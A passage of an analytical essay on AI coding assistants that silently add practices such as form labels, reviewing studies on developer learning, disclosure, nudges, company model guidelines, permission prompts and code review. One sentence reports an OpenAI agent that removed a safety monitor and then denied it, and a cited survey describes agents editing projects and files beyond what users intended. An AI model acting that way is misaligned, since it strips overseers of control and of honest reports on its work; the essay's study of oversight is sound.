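### Losing a tool after long use

All of these experiments took AI away after a few hours or, at most, a few weeks. No study of programmers seems to have removed an assistant after months of daily use and then checked which practices remained.

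Long-term evidence from other fields is mostly discouraging. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopy at several medical centres. In examinations done without AI, the detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may have contributed. The same paper cites a 30-month study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students, whose homework marks rose and closed-book exam marks fell after they started using AI.

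The colonoscopy result suggests that an assistant could also weaken habits developers already have. A developer who always labelled fields by hand may stop thinking about labels once an assistant supplies them, and then leave them out when working alone. The model experiment described earlier would not detect this, because its main comparison excludes people who already write labels.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025, looking for a style of practice that suggests AI use. Among users with no link to two elite competitions, those who showed more of this style improved more slowly. But among newer users who had reached one of those competitions, where AI is forbidden, a larger shift towards the style was associated with better results. This may be because people who use AI to practise more effectively qualify, while those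 who let it do the practice for them don't. The users chose how to practise, so the records can't establish that AI caused either pattern.

A US export control directive cut off all customers from Anthropic's Fable 5 from June 12 to July 1, 2026. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used the suspension to study how often developers' pull requests were merged. But developers could still use slightly weaker models, which may also add labels. *Beyond Code* (2025) examines a sudden loss of access to ChatGPT and describes earlier research in which Italian users' output did not change significantly overall when they lost it. Research of this kind measures how much people produce and how good it is. To look for carry-over, researchers could compare the forms developers built by hand during an outage with those they built before they ever used an assistant.

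Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh, and 73% were concerned that AI could harm collaboration, learning or skill growth. These concerns are opinions about risk, and many of the same people also said AI had taught them something.

### What the tests leave out

Finishing the Trio tasks required the developer or an AI tool to use Trio correctly, and the quiz covered how to do that. The equivalent for the newsletter form would be a quiz on how a form sends an address to the server. The task doesn't require a label, so even a developer who studies the code until the form works may never think about it. This suggests that people learn less about unrequested practices than about the task itself. However, a label is much simpler than Trio, and a person can copy the pattern without understanding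 it.

People who worked without AI in these experiments had to figure out the material, and learned from doing so. But a developer who has never heard of labels won't learn about them by building a form alone, because a missing label causes no error message. The fair comparison is therefore with developers who never see the practice. Someone who uses AI could learn more about labels than those developers do, even if they learn far less about Trio than someone who works through it without AI.

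Quizzes also measure what people can do when asked, while carry-over concerns what they do unprompted. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that, in experiments on arithmetic and reading, people who lost AI after 10 to 15 minutes gave up more often than people who had never had it. A developer who stops labelling fields when the assistant is gone may likewise still know how to do it but not make the effort.

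### Reasons to expect carry-over

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews research on how AI affects learning. It finds that the effects on what people can do without AI range from clearly negative to clearly positive. The outcome seems to depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking, although the review says this is unproven.

The best evidence that people can learn from AI's examples without much effort comes from a study of cover letters. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 2,238 people a short lesson on five principles of clear writing, such as "less is more". Some then practised on a letter with an AI tool that rewrote it according to the principles, some practised alone and some did not practise. Afterwards, everyone rewrote a new letter without AI and with pasting disabled.

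People who practised with AI made about a quarter as many keystrokes during practice as those who practised alone, but they wrote better letters in the test. The advantage was about 0.4 standard deviations and was just as large a day later. In a further experiment, people who only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten improved as much as those who practised with the tool.

They also did not think they had learned more than the others. That resembles a silent improvement, though asking people to rate their learning in general is a poor test of whether they noticed it. The bigger difference from a form label is that Lira and colleagues named and explained the principles before anyone saw an example, so people knew what to look for. A developer who receives an unexplained label has had no such lesson.

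In Yakura and colleagues' picture game, described earlier, people were given no lesson but still reused the chatbot's preferred words a few minutes after it had gone. Developers can also pick up knowledge from an assistant during ordinary programming. *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (2025) found that this happened with GitHub Copilot, as it does when two people program together.

Everyday use also involves far more repetition than any of these experiments. A web developer might see hundreds of labelled forms in a year. Even if each one has only a slight effect, an unlabelled form could eventually start to look wrong. An hour-long experiment would almost certainly miss such a gradual change.

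### Reasons to doubt it

Repetition may teach people little if they don't engage with what they see. Bergh and Vassar cite research showing that people often remember material better when they have to produce it or retrieve it from memory. As long as the assistant keeps supplying labels, a developer can accept many of them without ever having to produce or recall one.

In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), less effort was also associated with smaller gains. People who had asked AI for help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. People chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often.

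A developer who doesn't know why the label is there has no reason to spend time on it. Few CodeA11y participants mentioned accessibility even with explanations, and a developer who sees an unexplained label has even less information about what to do when the next form has a menu or checkboxes instead of an email field.

Some practices are probably more likely than others to remain without the assistant. A programmer has to name every function anyway, so adopting the assistant's style takes no extra work, much as the players in the picture game had to say either "mug" or "cup". Form labels and tests are extra work that the developer can skip without breaking anything. Longer names with underscores therefore seem more likely than form labels to remain, and tests seem least likely because they take the most work.

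Imitation can also preserve the look of a practice and lose its function. A developer who remembers that forms have words beside their fields might write this:

```html
<label>Email address</label>
<input type="email" name="email">
```

The page looks right, but nothing connects the label to the field. A researcher who only counted labels in unaided work would record this as carry-over.

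## Does making a practice visible help developers notice and learn it?

A developer who copies the words beside a field, but not the code that connects them to it, has seen the practice without learning how it works. An assistant could prevent this by drawing attention to the label when it adds one. It could do so in several ways, some of which demand much more of the developer than others:

| Method | What it might look like for the newsletter form |
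|---|---|
| Show the exact change | The editor marks the `label` line as an addition to accept or reject |
| Give a measured benefit | "This removes one accessibility error" |
| Explain the reason | "Screen readers use the label to name the field" |
| Ask a question | "How will a blind visitor know what to type here?" |
| Leave a step to the developer | The assistant adds an empty label and waits for the wording |

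Nobody seems to have compared all five in one experiment. The evidence comes from separate studies of different practices, and few of the studies tested what people did later.

### Showing the change and its benefit

Barrocas, Nisi and colleagues (2026), in *EcoAssist*, combined a visible change with a measured benefit. Their assistant reduces the energy web pages use, something few developers think about. A developer writes a page or has a general model such as GPT-5 generate it, then runs EcoAssist, which looks for wasteful code and proposes changes such as compressing images, delaying scripts that the page doesn't need at once, and removing unused styling. The editor shows the old and new versions side by side with the differences marked, and estimates the saving in joules and as a percentage. The developer can accept or reject each change and preview the result.

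To build it, the researchers measured the energy a laptop used for 500 web pages, improved the pages with existing optimisation tools, and measured again. They then trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the changes that reliably saved energy.

EcoAssist was tested on 500 other pages, all large and heavy with scripts. GPT-5 had generated half of them, and the rest came from a public collection made for detecting phishing sites. Energy use fell by 13.4% on average, and 93% of the pages used less energy than before.

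The published statistics don't fit a sample of 500 pages. The 95% interval for the average saving, 10.2% to 16.6%, is about three times as wide as the reported variation between pages implies. The paper also reports no significant difference between the savings on GPT-5's pages (15.4%) and on the others (11.5%), but a gap of that size would be clearly significant with 250 pages of each kind. Both results would fit a sample of about 50 pages. The average saving is well above zero at either sample size.

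Twenty developers, mostly early in their careers, each spent 45 to 60 minutes building a personal portfolio page and optimising it. The optimised pages used 15.9% less energy on average. Fifteen people accepted every change, and the other five rejected one or two, for example to keep an image at full quality. One participant said that seeing the changes "gave me confidence nothing important was being removed". But five participants noticed missing content or altered input boxes in the optimised page, so developers may not foresee a change's effect even when the change is marked.

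A measured benefit can also mislead because EcoAssist shows developers only the energy saved on the page, not the energy its model uses. The average saving was 1.55 joules per visit, enough to run a ten-watt bulb for about a sixth of a second. Barrocas and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.1 watt-hours for one long request to the model. At the measured saving, the page would need about 7,200 visits to offset that request. Their own estimate is 80,000 to 100,000 page views for 200 requests, or 400 to 500 views per request. It is lower because it assumes that each view uses much more energy than they measured in the study.

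### Were the developers more aware?

Barrocas and colleagues report that EcoAssist increased awareness of energy use. They measured this with three questions they wrote themselves. Participants answered on a five-point scale right after the session, and the average was 4.65 for understanding the code's energy use, 4.35 for being able to identify improvements, and 4.05 for feeling supported in making sustainable decisions.

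These ratings are high, but they can't show an increase because nobody answered the questions beforehand and no comparison group worked without EcoAssist. Participants also knew the study was about energy, and their answers were self-reported. The researchers did not check whether people could find a wasteful image in unfamiliar code. They also did not test anyone later, so the study provides no evidence of carry-over. One participant promised to "start paying more attention to page weight and bloat", but admitted never looking at page weight unless a site felt heavy.

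These ratings are not directly comparable with the four of 20 people who mentioned accessibility after using CodeA11y. Participants in that study were not told its purpose and answered an open question, whereas participants in this one were told the subject and gave ratings about it. No study seems to have compared a silent assistant with one that shows the same additions for approval.

The difference in design probably matters. CodeA11y included accessible code in its answer to another request, so a developer could copy everything at once. EcoAssist's users already had a working page and only had to decide on the energy changes, so they could hardly miss what the assistant had introduced, at least during that hour.

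Making a practice visible also lets developers reject a useful addition. EcoAssist's users applied more than 90% of the edits it suggested, so visibility may not reduce adoption much. But they had volunteered to test an energy tool and worked with a researcher in the room, and developers facing a deadline may be less receptive.

### Choosing the moment

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied unprompted suggestions during ordinary work. Fifteen professional developers used an experimental feature of a JetBrains code editor on their own projects for five working days. The feature offered advice on code quality at three moments, through a small notice that developers could open, dismiss or ignore.

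The developers were most receptive after a commit, when they had just saved a finished piece of work, and opened 52% of the 155 suggestions shown then. They opened 46% of the 35 suggestions shown when the assistant classified a request as unclear. After declining an AI edit, they opened 31% of 39 suggestions and dismissed 62%. One developer said the suggestions after a declined edit felt "like advertisement", while another described being "still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code" after a commit.

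The difference between 52% and 46% could easily be due to chance. The low figure after declined edits is more convincing, although the suggestions went to only 18 machines, so a few people's habits could have strongly affected it. Opening a suggestion shows interest rather than agreement or learning.

Just after a commit seems a sensible time to tell the developer that the assistant added a form label, because the developer has finished the form but still remembers it. With a coding agent, there may be no such moment, because the agent can commit while the developer is doing something else.

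Developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to accept or copy code from a suggestion the assistant had offered, compared with 101.4 seconds when they had asked for help themselves. Kuo and colleagues interpret this as easier understanding. But the unprompted suggestions were usually ready-made changes, while 42% of the requested ones were example code that the developer still had to adapt. People may also have accepted the ready-made changes with less thought, which would be bad for learning. (The statistical test has a problem too, since it requires matched pairs and the researchers had drawn the cases at random.)

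Some suggestions revealed things developers had overlooked. One person had followed a library's guide without realising that loading a file could cause an error. The study did not test whether anyone handled such errors better afterwards.

### Asking before showing the code

A question can make developers think about an addition instead of just approving it. Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, tested seven ways of making novices work with code before they could use it. These included typing over the code, putting shuffled lines in order, finding errors the AI had inserted, and answering questions about the finished program.

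In a technique called *Lead-and-Reveal*, the assistant generates the code but hides it. It asks the learner what the program must do next, and shows the corresponding line once they have answered correctly or run out of attempts. For the newsletter form, it might ask how a screen reader will identify the field, then reveal the label.

In the first experiment, 82 students worked on basic data structure problems with one of the seven techniques or with immediate access to code and an explanation. They then solved similar problems without AI, and the Lead-and-Reveal group averaged 58.3%, compared with 31.5% for the immediate-access group. With only ten or eleven students per group, this large gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.058, with the threshold set at 0.007 to account for the many comparisons).

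A second experiment did not confirm the advantage. Forty-two students each tried a revised Lead-and-Reveal, immediate access, and *Trace-and-Predict*, in which they followed the program step by step and predicted its values. Their later scores without AI averaged 55.0% after Lead-and-Reveal, 57.6% after immediate access and 64.3% after Trace-and-Predict, again with no significant difference. Lead-and-Reveal, which had the highest average in the first experiment, had the lowest in the second. It also took 1.82 times as long as immediate access, and Trace-and-Predict took 2.66 times as long.

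The researchers nevertheless recommend Lead-and-Reveal, mainly because it seemed to help students judge their own ability. After each task, students rated their confidence that they could write or change similar code without AI. These ratings correlated with their later scores at 0.26 after Lead-and-Reveal, 0.16 after immediate access and 0.15 after Trace-and-Predict.

This is weak evidence. A correlation of 0.26 means that confidence accounted for only about 7% of the variation in scores. The published p-value of 0.017 fits 84 independent results, but the study had only 42 students, each with two test tasks. Counting each student once would give a p-value of about 0.10. The paper also reports no test of whether the difference between 0.26 and 0.16 is statistically significant, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

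Requiring people to explain the AI's code has better support. In Sankaranarayanan's repair task, described earlier, novices who had to explain the code did much better than those who could insert it freely. They did nearly as well as people who had never had AI, 69.2% of whom succeeded.

But the requirement may have worked partly by showing novices where to look. They had to say how the code handled updates to the program's data, and the fault they later had to repair was in that part. Of those in this group who repaired it, 64% said the requirement was the only reason they knew where to look. For the newsletter form, the assistant would therefore have to ask about the label itself.

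The evidence for withholding the solution altogether is less convincing. In *How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?*, Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues gave 19 students an assistant that asked questions and did not give complete answers. Novices did better on a later problem that they worked on without the assistant, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The study also had no comparison group, so practice alone might explain the improvement.

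### A second agent to do the teaching

These techniques interrupt the work every time. Mehra and colleagues, in *Agents That Teach*, propose that teaching should happen alongside the work and only when it is worthwhile. They set out six principles:

- **Contextual:** a lesson concerns the code or decision the developer has just dealt with.
- **Grounded:** it draws on the coding agent's reasoning, including rejected alternatives and doubts, as well as the code.
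- **Ambient:** it appears in the editor without blocking work, and the developer chooses when to open it.
- **Selective:** the system stays quiet unless there is something worth learning.
- **Adaptive:** the lesson depends on what this developer already knows.
- **Closed-loop:** the system checks whether the developer has learned it, and uses the answer to choose later lessons.

The SHIELD prototype applies these principles through several agents. It instructs the coding agent to record each change, the reason for it, the alternatives and its confidence. Another agent picks out the concepts involved and compares them with a map of what the developer seems to know. If it finds a likely gap, it queues a question. The developer answers when convenient, receives a short lesson if the answer reveals a gap, and then takes a brief comprehension check.

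In one demonstration, a coding agent changed how a program retries failed messages from a payment service. The new version waited longer after each failure and randomly varied the delay. SHIELD asked the developer for the key idea behind the change, judged the answer partly correct and generated a lesson on the rest.

Mehra and colleagues have not yet evaluated SHIELD in a user study. They report promising feedback from demonstrations inside Accenture, where they work, and plan to measure learning and productivity.

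Form labels would be a difficult case for SHIELD. It can build its first map from code the developer wrote without AI, on the assumption that they understand that code. If it counted a label written by an assistant as the developer's own work, it would treat labels as already known and never mention them. It also filters out concepts that seem too trivial, which might exclude labels because each is only one line. The agent's reasoning may not help either, since the website-building agents in Huq and colleagues' tests often left accessibility out of theirs.

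### Teaching modes in current tools

Anthropic's *Output styles* describes two optional teaching modes already available in Claude Code. In the *Explanatory* style, the agent does the task as usual and adds short notes to the conversation explaining its choices. In the *Learning* style, it also leaves a few lines for the developer to write, marks the place in the file and waits.

In the Explanatory style, the agent could well explain what a form label is for. In the Learning style, it is less likely to have the developer write one, because it does routine work itself and hands over only pieces that involve a real design decision. Neither style guarantees that the agent will explain any particular addition. The agent can also delegate work to certain *subagents*, separate assistants with their own instructions, whose responses the chosen style doesn't change.

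There seems to be no published test of whether either style teaches developers anything. *Agentic Education* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports that 27 people felt more capable after a course taught through Claude Code, but the results were self-reported and the course was about using Claude Code itself. Sapoglu and Mohamed (*Learning, Not Just Coding*, 2026) built an assistant with three teaching modes, including one that guides learners with questions, but compared it with an unrestricted assistant only in made-up scenarios, without learners.

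Both of Claude Code's teaching styles are off by default. Developers who turn them on would probably have asked for explanations anyway. Someone who has never heard of form labels has no particular reason to turn on a teaching style. Another built-in style, *Concise*, makes the agent explain less.

### What a lesson costs

Time is the easiest drawback to measure. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, novices who had to explain the code took 64.6 minutes to build their program, compared with 48.2 minutes for those with unrestricted AI. They had to give an explanation between six and seven times on average, so each one added about two and a half minutes. That may be worthwhile for code that someone will have to repair. For a form label, a one-sentence explanation would take a few seconds.

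Explanations also take mental effort. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) measured mental workload by reaction time while people read code, and found that the workload was higher with AI assistance. It stayed higher during a quiz afterwards, when people no longer had the AI.

Developers may also learn to get past a prompt without learning the practice it is meant to teach. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, 62% of the rejected explanations merely repeated the prompt or the names in the code. CodeA11y's users read its reminders at first but later closed them. Mehra and colleagues warn that developers learn to ignore prompts that appear too often, so they made SHIELD selective.

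Kuo and colleagues found no such decline. Developers opened about the same share of suggestions throughout the five days, but the number of active machines fell from 18 to 8. If the people who found the notices annoying stopped using the editor first, the share could have stayed steady even though many had lost patience. Five days may also be too short to show a decline, since people learn to ignore a familiar warning over months.

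Many developers don't want a lesson while they are working. Of the novices who had to explain their code, 72% at first called the requirement annoying or an obstacle. In the field study, one professional wanted detailed comments in the code and documentation, while another saw "no need for explanation text". Some wanted a review after every commit, and others found the existing notices excessive. An assistant that explains every form label will waste the time of developers who already label forms properly.

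## Should an assistant say what it added, and who should check?

When an assistant labels a newsletter sign-up form without mentioning it, it takes none of the developer's time, and a blind visitor can subscribe as soon as the page goes online. But the developer becomes responsible for code they don't know about. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on the practice and partly on whether anyone would notice a bad one.

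### The case for quiet defaults

The people who most need the label are not part of the conversation between developer and assistant. A blind subscriber gains nothing by waiting until the developer has learned about accessibility, and the wait could be long. Mowar and colleagues quote Lazar and colleagues, who wrote in 2004 that it was unclear why so many websites remained inaccessible when tools and guidelines were available. Webmasters at the time generally wanted accessible sites but cited a lack of time, training and support from managers and clients, along with poor software and confusing guidelines. In 2020, Patel and colleagues surveyed 77 technology professionals, who gave much the same answers.

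Some tools already help people who don't know what to ask for. In a survey that Mowar and colleagues cite, only 10% of older adults knew what "accessibility" meant, and the rest were missing out on useful settings. Researchers wrote a script that enlarges each web page as far as it can without causing other problems, so readers benefit without learning the word. But those readers can see what has changed, while a developer looking at the newsletter form mostly can't.

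Every tool also has defaults. An assistant has to return code in some form, and leaving out a label that identifies what it added is as much a default as including one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives a similar reason for having defaults. A request for code leaves open whether the user wants an explanation or just code that runs, and a model that worked this out each time would be less predictable.

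### The case against, and some replies

A developer who doesn't know what a form field's label does can break it without noticing, and has no reason to disagree if a designer calls it redundant. Mowar and colleagues conclude that silent improvement does not replace awareness and education.

When an assistant adds something without telling the developer, it also takes a choice away from the person whom employers and clients hold responsible for the code. A toolmaker can use such silent additions to favour its own products, and a developer who has stopped checking the helpful ones will probably not check those either.

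Someone who favours quiet defaults can reply that developers already publish a lot of code they have never read, most of it in libraries. If the developer later breaks the label, blind visitors are no worse off than they would have been without it. The objection about the developer's choice also has limited force. Paternalism means overriding people for their own good, but the label is for blind visitors, and developers have little claim to a freedom to exclude them. This argument doesn't justify silently choosing a naming style or a component library, because no third party needs either.

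The critic's better answer is that the blind visitor benefits just as much if the assistant tells the developer about the label. The visitor's interests therefore justify adding the label, but not adding it silently. Defenders of silence would have to show that disclosure makes developers reject good additions or takes more attention than it is worth.

### Nudges and boosts

Behavioural scientists have debated this question for years in relation to *nudges*. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as a change in how options are presented that steers people predictably without forbidding any option or much changing economic incentives. The standard example is making one option the default. They also require a nudge to be easy to avoid. A developer can delete a label in a second, but only if they have seen it, so an unnoticed label hardly meets that condition.

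A *boost* builds people's competence to make better choices themselves. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, in *Nudging and Boosting* (2017), suggest telling a boost from a nudge by removing the intervention. It was probably a boost if people keep the new behaviour, and a nudge if they return to the old one. For a coding assistant, the same test shows carry-over, meaning whether developers keep a practice when they work without the assistant.

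A boost needs the person's cooperation, so it can't be secret. Mowar and colleagues suggest working up to a boost by first letting developers benefit from accessible code, then gradually explaining the ideas behind it. They also suggest asking developers "can you describe what's in this image?" instead of requesting "alternative text", a term they may never have heard.

Thaler and Sunstein judge nudges by the philosopher John Rawls's *publicity principle*, under which a government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. A toolmaker could easily say in public, "We label fields so that people who use screen readers can fill them in." It would have more trouble saying, "We recommend our own product because we profit from it." The principle separates these cases well, but it tests only whether the maker could defend the default, and the maker usually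 judges that itself. Publishing the instructions is a stricter test because outsiders can then object, but it doesn't cover defaults that come from training, which nobody wrote down.

In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues found that a default still influenced people who were told about it. Participants filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a document about the medical treatment they would want if they were too ill to say, on a form with a default answer. The researchers told them about the default either beforehand or afterwards, with a chance to revise their choices. Warnings also did not reduce the influence of the opinionated writing assistant described earlier, and EcoAssist's users accepted most of the changes it showed them.

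None of these experiments involved form labels, but they suggest that explaining the labels in a sentence would lead few developers to remove them. Disclosure may also do little to counter bad defaults. If people mostly go along with defaults they know about, telling them that the assistant picked its maker's product may change few decisions. It would still give a colleague something to question and help whoever has to repair the code later.

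The remaining argument for silence is that developers have limited attention. An agent's change can contain dozens of small additions, and a developer who has to read about all of them may soon stop reading the reports.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. Under it, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and respect standards that users take for granted, such as staying with the programming language they already use. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but need not fix them.

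On this reading, adding a label to the new newsletter form is part of doing the job properly. If Claude sees unlabelled fields elsewhere on the website, it should mention them and let the developer decide whether to fix them.

The constitution supports adding the label more clearly than it supports mentioning it. Claude should share relevant information by default, but other considerations can outweigh this. It must not pursue hidden agendas or influence people in ways that bypass their reason. Anthropic's warning sign for manipulation resembles the publicity principle. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Adding a label easily passes this test, even if Claude never mentions it.

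Anthropic accepts that people will rely on Claude, as long as they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. A restaurant owner who needs a newsletter form probably wouldn't mind never hearing about labels, but a student who has said they want to become a web developer would probably want the explanation. Many professionals fall somewhere in between, and a one-line request doesn't show where.

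The constitution also gives Anthropic's interests no special weight in how Claude advises or helps people. Claude Code's preference for Anthropic's software is hard to reconcile with this principle. The preference came mostly from the tool's instructions, so good principles for a model do not guarantee neutral defaults in a product built on it.

### What OpenAI asks of GPT

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to do more than interpret specific instructions, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The guidance now follows five values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes two that apply directly to the form. *Care* is a reason to add the label, because it includes attending to the circumstances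 of the people affected and following professional norms. *Human agency* means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is a reason to tell the developer about the label.

According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases its users did not anticipate, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. The passage recommends that GPT raise considerations a person may have overlooked, without treating its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

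An assistant could follow this by adding the label, telling the developer and leaving them free to remove it. If the developer deletes the label, the assistant may explain what blind visitors will lose. It should not quietly put the label back on the assumption that a better-informed developer would want it.

*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Spec also expects the model to state its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently, when something is unclear, sensitive or costly. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent that pays bills automatically checks with the user first if the bank details have changed. Adding a label takes little effort and is easy to undo, so the model wouldn't need to ask first. It should ask before making a change like the one described earlier, in which Gemini replaced a free speech framework with a paid service.

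Disclosure has become easier to switch off. Mowshowitz notes that the principle on controlling and communicating side effects has moved from "root" level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, to user level. Under the 2025 rules, either the user or the company that builds a product on the model can explicitly override a user-level principle. If that still holds, a programmer could tell the agent to stop reporting trivial additions, which seems sensible, but a toolmaker could also turn the reports off for its customers. Mowshowitz regrets the change but also mentions the view that it makes no practical difference. A newly installed library is a clearer case of a side effect than a label, which may not count because it is part of the form the developer requested.

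OpenAI argues in *our approach to the model spec* that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. Labelling what an assistant added doesn't disobey anyone, but setting one default for millions of developers is a mild form of the same power, which is a good reason to do it openly.

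Both companies' texts describe how models should behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so someone still has to check the code.

### What people inspect before an agent acts

Coding agents often ask permission before they edit a file or run a command, and these requests could give developers a chance to catch practices they didn't ask for. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how people answer these requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

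Just under half of the 107 respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully. A third skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. Some looked only at particular details, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described seeing similar requests again and again and said, "So after that, I stopped caring". These answers are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people have become less careful than said so. They also cite a 93% approval rate for permission requests among Claude Code users.

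People reported checking requests more carefully when they seemed dangerous or out of place. About three-quarters took more care over requests to write, to delete or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so over unexpected requests. 81.3% said they were more willing to approve actions with a clearly limited scope, and 67.3% said they were less willing to approve actions that did not fit the task.

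These habits are reasonable for preventing damage, but they would let almost any form label through. The agent asks to edit the page that contains the form, as the developer expects. The developer may pay some attention because it is a write request, but the edit is small, fits the task and is easy to undo. An edit that looks just as ordinary could add a database command open to injection.

Salerno and colleagues similarly distinguish what an agent is permitted to do from what the user intended. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another interviewee found that agents with full permission created extra files and edited the README, the project's introductory document. The agents may have stayed within their permissions in both cases.

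Most people also check the agent's work at some point. Of the 115, 73.9% reviewed its changes themselves, and 67.0% looked at its logs or a record of its reasoning. But 42.1% of those who answered the permission questions sometimes stopped reading the reasoning early or skipped it because they were short of time, tired or had too much information. An interviewee with three hours to deliver something described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it, which would leave both the label and the injection flaw in place.

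The survey recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so its percentages may not represent developers in general. Respondents reported what they usually do, not whether they had found a particular addition. Their confidence is also a poor guide, since 73.0% believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour but 62.6% doubted whether agents did what they claimed.

### Reviewing what nobody requested

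A reviewer who asks only whether the form works has no reason to look at the label. The reviewer also needs to ask, "What does this change do that nobody asked for?" The table applies that question to four additions that could all accompany a working newsletter form.

| Unrequested practice | What a permission request may show | What an automatic checker may do |
|---|---|---|
| A label linked to the field | An ordinary edit | Pass the field, without mentioning who added the label |
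| A photograph with empty alternative text | An ordinary edit | Treat the photograph as decorative |
| An address pasted into a database command | An ordinary edit | Report a security flaw |
| A new component library | A request to install a package | List the new library, but not judge whether the project needs it |

**A list of additions.** The agent could attach a short list to each change:

```text
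Added beyond the request:
- A label linked to the email field, so that screen readers can
  name it. If you rename the field's id, update the label too.
- A test that submits the form with an empty address.
```

In the permission study, 57.9% of participants wanted lasting records or audit logs, and 47.7% wanted more openness about what agents do. Nobody seems to have tested whether a list of the assistant's additions helps reviewers catch bad ones or developers remember good ones. Salerno and colleagues warn that more information doesn't always make oversight easier, and recommend making the important parts easier to find. A useful list would therefore leave out trivial formatting and include anything that needs upkeep, costs money, affects security or is invisible on the page.

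The list is also only as reliable as the agent that writes it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. An ordinary omission is more likely, since a model that adds labels to every form may not classify them as additions. Software could check independently by running Goel and colleagues' removal test on each change and listing the blocks it marks as unneeded. That list would probably include the label, which would be a fault in a tool for deleting unnecessary code but is useful for telling someone what was added.

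A written project rule, such as "Label every form field" in an AGENTS.md file, turns an unrequested practice into a requested one. Colleagues can read the rule and argue about it, and reviewers can check whether the agent followed it. About half of the people in the permission study set limits in advance, through configuration or written instructions. The evidence that rules change agents' output is fairly good, since both the accessibility Skills and the instruction to keep a named service had an effect. But agents don't always follow rules, and rules can break things, as one of the Skills did.

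Rules about which actions to allow may be harder to write. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that people wrote themselves stopped less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer. People chose "ask" for most of their rules, which sent the decisions back to them, and they explicitly approved most of the overreach.

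**Automatic checkers** have the best evidence for finding faults, because they don't depend on anyone's attention. In one project that Liu and colleagues followed, an unused variable disappeared the next day in a commit that mentioned a style-checker error. A team can run an accessibility checker on every change, so that it also covers a label that someone breaks months later. The team should not leave this to the agent, which may never test accessibility unless asked.

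Mowar and colleagues cite research showing that automated tools often detect fewer than half of WCAG violations and also raise false alarms. A team should first try its checker on a form like the newsletter one, because some checkers accept a placeholder in place of a label. A person still has to judge whether an image description is good. Checkers also do little to raise developers' awareness, because if the assistant always adds the label, the checker has nothing to report, and the developer may never learn about labels from either tool.

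Every few months, a developer could build a small form in an empty project with the assistant off, then compare it with recent assisted work. Any practice missing from the unaided form comes only from the tool. Nobody seems to have tested this as a safeguard. The closest support comes from the beginners who regularly changed Codex's programs by hand and later kept up without it. Some developers may refuse, as many did when METR asked them to do tasks without AI.

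Whether the exercise is worth the time depends on the practice. If the assistant is always available and a checker catches missing labels, not everyone on a team needs the habit of adding them. It's harder to do without people who recognise an unsafe database command, because someone has to judge the code when the assistant gets it wrong and the scanner misses it.
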